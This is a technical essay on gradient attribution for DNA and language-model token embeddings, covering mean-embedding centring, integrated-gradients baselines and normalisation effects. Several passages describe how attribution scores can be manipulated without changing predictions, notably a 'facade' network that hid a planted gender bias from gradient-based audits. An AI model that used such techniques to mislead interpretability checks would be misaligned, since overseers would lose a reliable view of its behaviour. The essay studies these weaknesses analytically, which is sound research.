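AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, also scores individual variants using only forward passes. It predicts outputs for the reference sequence and the sequence with the variant, then summarises the difference, according to Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*. This can take a lot of computing power. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils AlphaGenome 2 to predict the impact of genetic variants* reports that the new model needs more than the original and does not yet replace it.

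For the human reference genome, much of that computation has already been done. In September 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains precomputed effects for over 9 billion single-letter changes. That is about three changes for each of the genome's roughly 3 billion positions, which amounts to ISM on the whole genome. Researchers who study a newly designed sequence, or several variants in combination, still have to run the model themselves or use a faster approximation such as a gradient.

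## Does the same argument hold for token embeddings?

Tokens are categories, as DNA letters are, and language-model gradients have part of the same problem. Gradient × input on token embeddings contains a term that depends on the embeddings' position relative to the origin, which can change without affecting any prediction. But nearly all language models have more tokens than embedding dimensions, so their gradients lack the component that, for one-hot DNA, points strictly away from the data.

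### From one-hot gradients to embedding gradients

Majdandzic and colleagues expect their correction to work for RNA and proteins but do not apply it to text. The link to token embeddings rests on a short, unpublished derivation.

Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, $t$ the token present at a position, and $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding there. The embedding is the one-hot vector times the matrix $E$, so by the chain rule the one-hot gradient in channel $v$ is

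$$G_v = e_v \cdot g.$$

For the token present, this is $e_t \cdot g$, the usual gradient × input score. The mean over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v e_v \cdot g = \bar e \cdot g,$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean embedding. The off-simplex component of the one-hot gradient therefore equals $\bar e \cdot g$ in every channel, and the corrected score is

$$G_t - \mu = (e_t - \bar e)\cdot g.$$

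As with DNA, the corrected score is the negative of a first-order estimate of how much the output would change, on average, if a random token from the vocabulary replaced this one. It takes almost no compute, because $\bar e$ is the same for every text.

The line of code that Majdandzic and colleagues give for DNA would not make the same correction to token-embedding gradients. It subtracts the mean over the array's last axis, which holds the four letters for DNA but the embedding dimensions for tokens. The mean over embedding dimensions is not the off-simplex component that the correction is meant to remove.

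### Moving the origin

Take any fixed vector $c$, subtract it from every embedding, and add it back right after the lookup. The rest of the network receives the same vectors as before, so the model behaves identically on every possible text. The gradient $g$ is also the same. But gradient × input changes to

$$(e_t - c)\cdot g = e_t \cdot g - c \cdot g.$$

In one-hot terms, this subtracts $c \cdot g$ from all $V$ channels at a position, a kind of change that is also undetectable from real DNA sequences. Choosing $c = \bar e$ gives the corrected score. Subtracting $\bar e$ is the same operation as centring the first-layer filters of a DNA network, with the embedding matrix as the first layer and $c$ as the bias. It also puts the scores in the zero-sum gauge, which Zamuner and De Los Rios call the Ising gauge.

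BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token embedding. The position vectors can absorb the constant $c$, so neither model needs an extra component to add it back.

The corrected score is the same whatever the value of $c$, since shifting every embedding also shifts their mean.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made the same argument for images. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy and shifted the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Adjusting the first-layer biases kept the predictions and gradients identical, but the gradient × input map changed. This method gives a score of zero wherever the input is zero, which is the black background in the first encoding and the fully white parts of the digit in the second.

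They went further and designed a shift that made the scores for one chosen image take the shape of a hand-drawn cat. The same trick works for text. To give the tokens of one text any desired scores $s_l$, one needs a vector $c$ with

$$c \cdot g_l = e_{t_l}\cdot g_l - s_l$$

at every position $l$. That is one linear equation per token, with as many unknowns as the embedding has dimensions. It has a solution whenever the gradients at the different positions are linearly independent. The smaller version of BERT has 768 embedding dimensions and accepts at most 512 tokens, so this is possible even for the longest text it can take. A single constant could then dictate the gradient × input scores of a whole page without changing a prediction anywhere.

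Nobody picks $c$ this way in an ordinary model. A person chooses how to encode pixels, whereas training determines a language model's embeddings. The question is how far the embeddings are from the origin and whether that distance affects the scores.

### Models that use the embedding matrix twice

Many language models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to predict the next one, which is called weight tying. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final hidden state $h$ with each token's embedding, which gives one logit per token. Subtracting $c$ from every embedding in the shared matrix therefore lowers all the logits by the same amount, $c \cdot h$. Such a shift doesn't change the output of the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities.

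Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use this fact in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. They subtract the mean output embedding after every training step, which keeps the logits from growing too large without changing the loss.

The argument fails if the model applies a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax. Google's Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$ to keep it within bounds. Subtracting 10 from logits of 30 and 20 widens the gap between their transformed values from 5.4 to 7.8, so the probabilities change. For attribution, one can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and subtracting $\bar e \cdot g$ from the finished score.

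Explaining a raw logit raises a different problem. Because $c \cdot h$ depends on the text, two models with identical probabilities can have different gradients for the same logit, and subtracting $\bar e \cdot g$ does not fix this. It is safer to explain the token's log-probability or the difference between two logits.

### Where the analogy stops

For DNA, the correction removes a direction in which no two real letters differ. One-hot token vectors have such a direction too, but the network only receives embeddings, so what matters for the embedding gradient is the affine hull of the embeddings. The hull of $V$ points has at most $V - 1$ dimensions. The first layer of the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues trained has 24 filters, so at each filter position the four letters are four points in a 24-dimensional space. Their hull has at most three dimensions, which leaves at least 21 directions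 in which no data lie. The hull of 50,000 token embeddings in a 768-dimensional space usually fills the space, which leaves no such directions.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the two-dimensional embeddings (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), and the gradient is $g = (1, 0.5)$. The mean embedding is (3, 0), so the correction subtracts 3 from each score. Adding a fourth token at (2, 0) moves the mean to (2.75, 0), so the correction subtracts 2.75 instead.

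| Embedding | Gradient × input | Corrected, three tokens | Corrected, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (3, −1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | – | −0.75 |

With three tokens, the situation is the same as with DNA. The hull is the vertical line on which the first coordinate, $e_1$, is 3, so replacing one token with another never changes $e_1$. Adding $9(e_1 - 3)$ to the network's output changes no prediction, but the gradient becomes (10, 0.5) and the three scores rise to 30.5, 30 and 29.5. The corrected scores remain 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

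With four tokens, the hull is the whole plane. Going from (3, 0) to (2, 0) is a horizontal step between two real tokens, with an estimated effect of −1. The added term can now be detected too, because it lowers the output for the fourth token by 9.

In general, if the hull fills the space, the differences between the channels of the one-hot gradient determine $g$. In the example, the difference between the second and fourth tokens gives the horizontal part, 1, and the difference between the first and second gives the vertical part, 0.5. For a fixed embedding matrix, $\bar e \cdot g$ then follows from the estimated effects of swaps. The mean gradient for DNA could be pure noise because it was independent of those effects, whereas for text it is a combination of the same slopes that the correction keeps. Subtracting it is still worthwhile because it makes the score independent of the origin,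 but it does not remove a part of the gradient that the data don't constrain.

Measurements on trained models fit this picture. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) is mainly about how optimizers place embeddings, but it also reports the smallest singular value of each embedding matrix relative to the largest. With the standard optimizer, this ratio was between 0.3% and 1.2%. Because the ratio is above zero, the embeddings span every dimension, so their hull can lack at most one dimension. It would lack one only if all 50,000 or so embeddings satisfied the same linear equation exactly, as the first three tokens in the example do.

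Models with small alphabets are the exception. A model that reads raw bytes has 256 ordinary tokens, and a protein model has about 20, which is often fewer than the number of dimensions in the model's embeddings. For such models, the argument about DNA applies in full.

### Is there a curved surface instead?

Anders and colleagues projected image gradients onto a curved surface that the images lie near. Token embeddings could in principle lie near such a surface even if no flat subspace smaller than the entire space contains them all. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on four open models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. Their method counts how many other tokens lie within a given distance of a token. On a smooth surface the count grows as a power of the distance, and the exponent is the surface's dimension. A sudden change in the exponent is evidence against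 a smooth surface near that token.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Embedding dimensions | Median local dimension, short distances | Median local dimension, longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 768 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 4,096 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 4,096 | 108 | 5 |

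Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, so the paper's title is stronger than the counts suggest, although passing the test does not show that a token lies on a smooth surface. The failures also depend on an estimate of how sharply the surface could curve, which was made by inspecting plots. If the surface curves more sharply than estimated, the tokens that fail could still lie on it.

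The local dimensions are more informative for attribution, and they vary widely even within a model. In Pythia, a quarter of the tokens have a local dimension of 2 or less at short distances, and another quarter have 235 or more. A projection would have to keep a different number of directions at almost every token. In Llemma it would typically keep all 4,096, but in Mistral nearby tokens spread out in far fewer directions than the embedding has. It may make sense to treat "off-manifold" as a matter of degree for tokens, with the gradient less trustworthy in directions where few embeddings differ. But that doesn't lead to a correction as simple as subtracting a mean.

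### Same predictions, different slopes

Even when the hull fills the space, text does not determine the gradient at a token, because the embeddings are isolated points. In the four-token example, one can add

$$-4(e_1 - 3)(e_1 - 2)$$

to the network. This is zero for all four tokens, so no prediction changes. But at (3, 1) the gradient goes from (1, 0.5) to (−3, 0.5), and the corrected score drops from 0.75 to −0.25. Centring the embeddings offers no protection, just as subtracting the mean did not help against the $x_A x_C$ term in DNA.

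Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that something similar is possible in full-sized text models. They trained a small network, which they call a facade, to give nearly equal probabilities to all answers but have large gradients at chosen tokens, such as the first word of the text. They then merged it with an ordinary BERT classifier by placing the two networks' embeddings side by side and adding their outputs. The facade contributes almost nothing to the merged model's predictions but dominates its gradient.

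On sentiment classification, the merged and original models gave the same answer 99% of the time, with accuracies of 92.8% and 92.7%. The scores were the absolute value of gradient × input, normalised over the text. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score.

| Task | Gradient × input, original | Gradient × input, merged | IG, original | IG, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
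| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.75% | 97.4% | 0.96% | 2.9% |

Wang and colleagues deliberately biased the biography classifier by removing most female surgeons and male physicians from its training data. In the original model, words such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average token. After the researchers merged the model with a facade that favoured common words like "the", the gendered words scored 56% below average, so an auditor who relied on gradient × input would probably have missed the bias.

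Integrated gradients (IG) was mostly unaffected by the manipulation. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, IG too ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentiment examples.

The experiment did not include centred scores, so it is unclear how much of the manipulation worked through the mean embedding. The facade's training objective also rewarded large gradients directly, which ordinary training does not. The experiment therefore shows that text models can make the same predictions with very different gradients, but it does not show how misleading an ordinary model's gradients are.

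### How large is the mean embedding?

The correction has an effect only if the mean embedding is nonzero. It often is in practice, partly because of the optimizer. In next-token training, each step moves the output embedding of the correct token towards the hidden state and all the others away from it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that these updates sum to zero under plain gradient descent, so the mean embedding stays at its initial value. Adam's rescaling gives rare tokens relatively larger updates, so the updates no longer cancel and the embeddings drift together in a common direction, much as the channel sums drift in a DNA network's first layer.

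One measure of the drift is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding. With standard Adam, this ratio was 0.63 to 0.82 in models with 125 to 760 million parameters and 0.40 to 0.45 in models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion. It fell to between 0.01 and 0.14 with Coupled Adam, a modified optimizer that uses the same scaling for every token. The largest pair of models had ratios of 0.41 with standard Adam and 0.14 with Coupled Adam, but their losses were almost identical (2.131 and 2.129), so a good model doesn't need a large mean embedding.

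The drift originates on the output side, so it should mainly affect the input embeddings of models that tie their input and output matrices. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied embeddings resemble output embeddings more than input ones. After aligning the matrix of a tied one-billion-parameter OLMo model with the two matrices of an untied version, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. Untied input embeddings had moved little from their random starting values by step 20,000.

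For newer models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports the length of the mean embedding and the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. The cosines are more useful because the lengths are hard to compare when some models have longer embeddings than others. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the squared length of the mean equals the average cosine over all pairs, so the square root of the average cosine approximates the ratio that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

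| Model | Length of mean embedding | Average cosine | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

GPT-OSS's cosine of 0.05 suggests that its embeddings are long in general and share less of a common direction than Llama's. Shravan instead treats GPT-OSS as an extreme outlier because of its length of 21.99.

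SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie their embeddings, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 do not. The untied models have the smallest ratios, as expected, but they are also far larger, so either untying or size could explain the difference. According to Lopardo and colleagues, untying is now more common in models with several billion parameters or more. Qwen3 models, for instance, tie their embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion. The mean embedding is therefore likely to matter most in small models and in older ones such as BERT.

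### Which tokens belong in the average?

Many tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary rarely occur, but a plain average gives each of them as much weight as "the". In the four-token example, the token at (2, 0) moves the mean from 3 to 2.75. If it made up 1% of the tokens in real text and the others 33% each, a frequency-weighted mean would be 2.99, and the corrected score of (3, 1) would be 0.51 instead of 0.75. Any weights that add up to 1 make the score independent of the origin, so requiring that independence does not determine which weights to use.

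Some vocabulary entries never occur in text. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) counts 29,528 valid tokens and 994 invalid ones in BERT, and finds that their mean embeddings differ, with lengths of 0.937 and 1.154 respectively. The invalid tokens make up 3% of the vocabulary, so including them can shift the overall mean by at most about 7% of its length. Leaving them out is still sensible, since no text contains them.

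Rare tokens pose a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Lopardo and colleagues found that embedding length in the tied OLMo model rises with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls for the most common tokens. The unweighted mean of such an embedding matrix mostly reflects rare tokens, so subtracting it could leave common tokens with a shared offset.

A frequency-weighted mean seems the better default for text because it compares each token with what typically appears in its place. The plain mean is the exact counterpart of the DNA correction. Reporting both would be worthwhile because the difference between them is multiplied by a different gradient at each position, which can change how the tokens rank by attribution.

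### Using the length of the gradient

Many practitioners score a token by the length of its gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, and ignore the embedding. Moving the origin leaves $g$ unchanged, so this score does not depend on the mean embedding.

Bastings and colleagues found that gradient length identified planted tokens in BERT much more reliably than gradient × input did. The planted tokens determined the correct label, and the test was whether each method ranked them at the top. Across nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, gradient length had a precision of 0.87 to 1.0, and gradient × input had a precision of 0.29 to 0.59. BERT ties its embeddings and has a large mean embedding, so the off-simplex term might be part of the reason. But Bastings and colleagues did not test this, and in LSTMs gradient × input did better than gradient length in seven of the nine cases. The planted tokens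 were also new to the vocabulary, so their embeddings may have been unusual.

Gradient length also depends on an arbitrary choice, the scale of each embedding coordinate. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10, then dividing it by 10 after the lookup, leaves predictions the same but shrinks the first component of every gradient to a tenth. Two positions with gradients (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) have lengths of 1.12 and 0.8 before the change and 0.51 and 0.8 after it, so their order reverses. Gradient × input stays the same because the larger embedding coordinate compensates for the smaller gradient component. The corrected score, $(e_t - \bar e)\cdot g$, doesn't change when the embeddings are rescaled in this way or when the origin is moved.

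### A test that is still missing

None of the works discussed here measures how much $\bar e \cdot g$ contributes to token scores. The measurement would be simple. The off-simplex component of the one-hot gradient has $V$ equal entries, so its length is $\sqrt{V}\,|\bar e \cdot g|$, and the angle $\alpha$ between the gradient and the simplex satisfies

$$\sin\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{V}\,|\bar e \cdot g|}{\lVert E g \rVert}.$$

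This is the same angle that Majdandzic and colleagues measured for DNA. Computing it does not require a separate pass over the vocabulary for every token, because $\lVert Eg \rVert^2 = g^{\mathsf T}(E^{\mathsf T}E)\,g$ and the matrix $E^{\mathsf T}E$ is the same for every text.

The results would need to be compared with a baseline in which $g$ points in a random direction. The off-simplex share of its squared length, $\sin^2\alpha$, would then be roughly the square of the ratio in the last table. That is about 45% for SmolLM2 and 1% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 25% for DNA. Only a clear departure from this baseline would show that trained networks are especially sensitive or insensitive to the direction of the mean embedding.

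A large angle alone would not show that the gradient points away from the data. In the worked example, the angle falls only from 82° with three tokens to 79° with four, even though the hull grows from a line to the whole plane.

It also wouldn't show that the scores mislead anyone, because an offset shared by all positions doesn't affect the ranking. The test should therefore also compare rankings before and after centring, for example by counting how often the top token changes. Suppose a text with the four-token vocabulary contains the token (3, 1) with gradient (1, 0.5) and the token (3, −1) with gradient (0.2, −1). Gradient × input gives them scores of 3.5 and 1.6. After centring, the scores are 0.75 and 1.05, so the second token ranks first.

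One could test which ranking is better by repeating the planted-token experiment of Bastings and colleagues with centred scores. One could also replace each token with a few dozen random ones, run the model after each replacement, and compare the average drop in output with both scores. If the position of the origin makes gradient × input unreliable, centring should help most in small models with tied embeddings and make little difference in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

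## What happens to integrated gradients between a baseline and a token?

An integrated gradients (IG) score for text depends on how the model responds to vectors that belong to no token, because IG uses gradients along a line from a baseline to the real embeddings. This line can leave the set of token mixtures, as it does for one-hot DNA with an all-zero baseline. Even if it stays among the mixtures, it can pass through inputs unfamiliar to the model, because language models ordinarily receive only whole tokens in training. A baseline on the simplex, as for DNA, keeps the line among the mixtures but does not make them familiar to the model.

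### Four common baselines

An all-zero baseline seems to leave the mixtures at once, since halfway along the path there is half a token and nothing else. But the model receives only the embedding, and half of one token's embedding may also be a proper mixture of other tokens. The zero vector is itself a mixture if there are non-negative weights $p_v$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_v p_v\, e_v = 0.$$

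In the earlier four-token vocabulary, with embeddings (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1) and (2, 0), the zero vector is not a mixture of token embeddings, because every first coordinate is at least 2. Subtracting the mean embedding, (2.75, 0), from all four and adding it back after the lookup makes the zero vector a mixture without changing the model's behaviour. The meaning of a zero baseline therefore depends on the arbitrary position of the origin.

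After this shift, a zero baseline is the same as a mean-embedding baseline in the original model. The mean baseline gives the score $(e_t - \bar e)\cdot \bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged along the path. This score is the corrected gradient × input score with an averaged gradient, and it does not depend on the origin.

| Baseline | Does the path stay among mixtures? | Does the baseline occur in training? |
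|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Depends on the origin | No |
| Mean embedding | Yes | No |
| [PAD], the token that fills up short texts | Yes | Barely, if the software hides padding from the model |
| [MASK] | Yes | Yes in models like BERT, but among real words |

Autoregressive models, which predict the next token, usually have no [MASK] token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that their training also doesn't teach them to treat zeros or padding as missing information. For any baseline, the points between it and a token are vectors that do not occur in ordinary training.

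If leaving the mixtures were the main problem, the zero baseline should do worst. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues compared all four baselines in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025). They used a model based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that rates how much agency, or goal-directedness, a text expresses. They removed either the highest-scoring words or all the other words from about 4,700 tweets and sentences, and measured how much the rating changed.

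The four baselines performed similarly. [MASK] was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, while zeros, the mean and [PAD] were about equal. So in this model, neither an untrained baseline nor a path that may leave the mixtures did visible harm. Aghababaei and colleagues prefer zeros mainly because the model's rating of the zero baseline was closest to zero. That makes the scores add up to roughly the rating itself, but it doesn't make them more faithful.

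### What normalisation does to a scaled embedding

Zeros have a further problem in transformers, which repeatedly rescale their internal vectors. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean $m$ of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i = \frac{h_i - m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Doubling $h$ doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. If the model sees $h$ only after this step, its output satisfies $f(kh) = f(h)$ for every positive $k$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

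$$h \cdot \nabla f(h) = 0.$$

Gradient × input is therefore exactly zero, however much the output depends on $h$.

For example, suppose a toy model divides a two-dimensional embedding by its length and outputs the first coordinate. For the embedding (3, 4), the output is 3/5 = 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The gradient × input score is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. The output depends on the embedding's direction, but the score measures only how the output changes as the embedding gets longer or shorter.

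IG from zeros follows the direction in which the output doesn't change. The output is 0.6 along the whole path except close to the origin, where it drops to 0. If the model computes the length as $\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 0.0001}$, then 99.9% of the change happens in the first 5% of the path. Averaging the gradients at 20 equally spaced points, starting at 5%, gives a total attribution of about 0.001 instead of 0.6.

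Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove related results for several parts of a transformer. They take the gradient × input scores of a function's input and add the corresponding scores for its bias terms. For linear layers with ReLU, this sum equals the output. They call functions with this property complete, and show that

- the product of two complete functions has a sum of twice its output;
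- the quotient of two complete functions has a sum of exactly zero;
- for LayerNorm, gradient × input approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

The rule for products explains why the earlier toy network's gradient × input scores add up to 32 when its output is 16. The network squares its number of matches to GATA, so it multiplies a complete function by itself.

Mehri and colleagues also measured how far attributions were from adding up to their theoretical total in seven image transformers. IG with 50 steps and a zero baseline missed the total by 6.2 on average. Gradient × input, whose scores are not guaranteed to add up to it in transformers, missed by 8.3. In one model, IG was much further off than gradient × input (8.2 compared with 1.3). They prove that a fixed number of steps cannot rule out this instability. When they corrected the gradients of each type of layer, correcting LayerNorm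 made the largest difference to how well the scores identified important image regions.

### Why BERT is an exact case

BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token embedding and applies LayerNorm to the sum before the first attention layer. Let $e$ be the token embedding, $p$ the sum of the other two vectors, and $g$ the gradient, which is the same for all three. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$,

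$$g \cdot (e + p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \cdot e = -\,g \cdot p.$$

Gradient × input is zero for the summed embedding. For the token embedding alone, it is the negative of the score of the position and segment vectors, which is hard to interpret as a word's importance. This could be another reason, besides the large mean embedding, why gradient × input did so poorly on planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' BERT experiment. The centred score, $(e - \bar e)\cdot g$, avoids the problem because it compares the token with other tokens instead of with a shorter copy of itself.

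Adding a constant to every entry of a vector also doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the entries of $g$ add up to zero. The line of code that corrects DNA gradients would therefore subtract zero if applied to BERT's embeddings.

The IG path depends on what the software scales. If it shrinks the whole sum $e + p$ to zero, the output changes only at the origin, as in the toy model. If it shrinks only $e$, the sum turns gradually from the direction of $p$ to that of $e + p$, and the output can change along the whole path. RoBERTa normalises its embeddings in the same way as BERT, yet Aghababaei and colleagues found only small integration errors with a zero baseline and 300 steps, which suggests that their path did not shrink the whole sum.

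### When a residual connection bypasses the normalisation

Most current language models, including Llama, normalise only a copy of the embedding. The first attention layer $A$ reads the normalised copies, and a residual connection adds its output to the original embedding. If every embedding shrinks by a factor $\alpha$, the vector at a position becomes

$$h(\alpha) = \alpha e + A,$$

where $A$ stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The output can now depend on $\alpha$, because the original embedding shrinks relative to what the attention layer adds. Gradient × input is no longer zero in general, but it measures only the contribution of the original embedding. Whatever the first attention layer reads from a token, at that position or a later one, adds nothing to that token's score.

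These models mostly use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

$$N(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}}\; w_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $w_i$ a learned weight. The constant $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.00001 or 0.000001. With the larger value, 2,048 dimensions and an embedding of length 1 (roughly the figures for Llama-3.2-1B), $\varepsilon$ is not negligible near the baseline. Leaving out the learned weights, the normalised vector has 96% of its full length at $\alpha = 0.5$, 81% at 0.2, 33% at 0.05 and 7% at 0.01. The collapse that happens at a single point in theory is therefore spread over about the first fifth of the path.

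In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took one Llama-3.1-8B embedding in the middle of a text and reduced its length from about 1 to $10^{-30}$. The largest entry of its gradient stayed between 56 and 98, because the first attention layer adds vectors of ordinary size from earlier tokens to the embedding. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens, so without a beginning-of-text marker before it, its gradient grew in inverse proportion to the embedding's length.

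In xLSTM-7B, a recurrent model, the gradient of a mid-text token grew by more than 30 orders of magnitude, because a tiny embedding also cuts the model off from the earlier context.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline shrinks all token vectors together. Once their lengths fall below the level set by $\varepsilon$, no vectors of ordinary size remain to restore the scale, so gradients near the baseline should be large in a standard transformer too.

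### Large gradients on early tokens

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found such gradients in LLaMA-3.2 1B. For a sentence that leads the model to predict "liberal", the length of the gradient at the real input singled out "Columbia", while IG from an all-zero baseline gave disproportionately high scores to the first few tokens.

Near the baseline, at about $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients were very large and shrank roughly exponentially with distance from the start of the text. At intermediate points on the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern resembled the one at the real input only near the end of the path.

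They attribute the early peak to the attention sink, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their weight on the first tokens regardless of their meaning. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

A learned sink may be only part of the explanation. When all inputs are close to zero, the first layer's attention scores can be almost equal, so each position averages over itself and everything before it. If two successive layers do this with four tokens, the final position gets 52% of its content from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from the fourth. Early tokens dominate because the first layer has already mixed them into every later position. We can't tell from the sentence alone how much of the peak comes from this averaging and how much from a learned sink.

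### Does IG pick the wrong tokens?

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a story passage, and in IWSLT2017 it is to predict the last word of an English translation from German. They replaced each method's top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In the table, a more negative number means that the method picked tokens with more influence on the prediction. The last two columns show the same test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors.

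| Model and task | IG, zeros | Gradient × input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient × input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.27 | −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
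| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.08 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.02 | −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

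Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient × input on LLaMA-3.2 3B, and padding widened the gap. On Qwen2.5, the two methods were practically tied in all eight comparisons.

Gemma-3 gave the least stable results. When the test replaced tokens with zero vectors, IG was far behind on the 1B model but had the best score of any method on the 4B model's translations. Both differences disappeared when the test used padding instead. The padding test hardly separates the methods on the 1B model, where removing random tokens already scored −0.63 on LAMBADA. But replacing tokens with zero vectors also puts the model off-distribution, so the large differences in the zero-vector test may partly reflect how Gemma-3 reacts to such inputs.

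The paper's own methods don't use paths. They score a token by the length of the gradient of some quantity at the real input. Semantic Scope uses the target token's logit, Temperature Scope uses the model's confidence, and Fisher Scope uses the change in hidden state to which the predicted distribution is most sensitive. In the test with zeros, the best of the three significantly outperformed the better of IG and gradient × input in 10 of 12 cases, though by at most 0.16. Of the other two cases, the result on Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and IG did better on Gemma-3 4B.

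In these tests, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues computed both IG and gradient × input as the length of the vector of products of gradient and embedding. IG usually sums these products over all dimensions, which lets positive and negative products cancel.

The difference can be large near zero. In the toy model that divides by length, the products at $\alpha$ are $0.384/\alpha$ and $-0.384/\alpha$, ignoring $\varepsilon$. They add up to zero, but each grows without limit towards the baseline. When scored by length, gradient × input gives 0.54, while IG gives 1.95 with 20 steps and 2.32 with 40, and doesn't converge as the number of steps grows. Some of IG's poor results may therefore come from this way of scoring.

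They also didn't test other baselines, so their results can't distinguish the harm of leaving the set of mixtures from the harm of passing through unfamiliar mixtures. It is too early to reject IG in general. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models and vision-language models, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. In the RoBERTa study, IG with an all-zero baseline outperformed both DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

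### Models can make sense of some mixtures

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found that models don't generally respond to mixtures of embeddings with nonsense. If they did, every IG path would be suspect. The researchers replaced one word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and varied the weights. As the weight shifted toward "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether these were red changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model treated every mixture as a fruit, and it grammatically continued a sentence about buying some of them.

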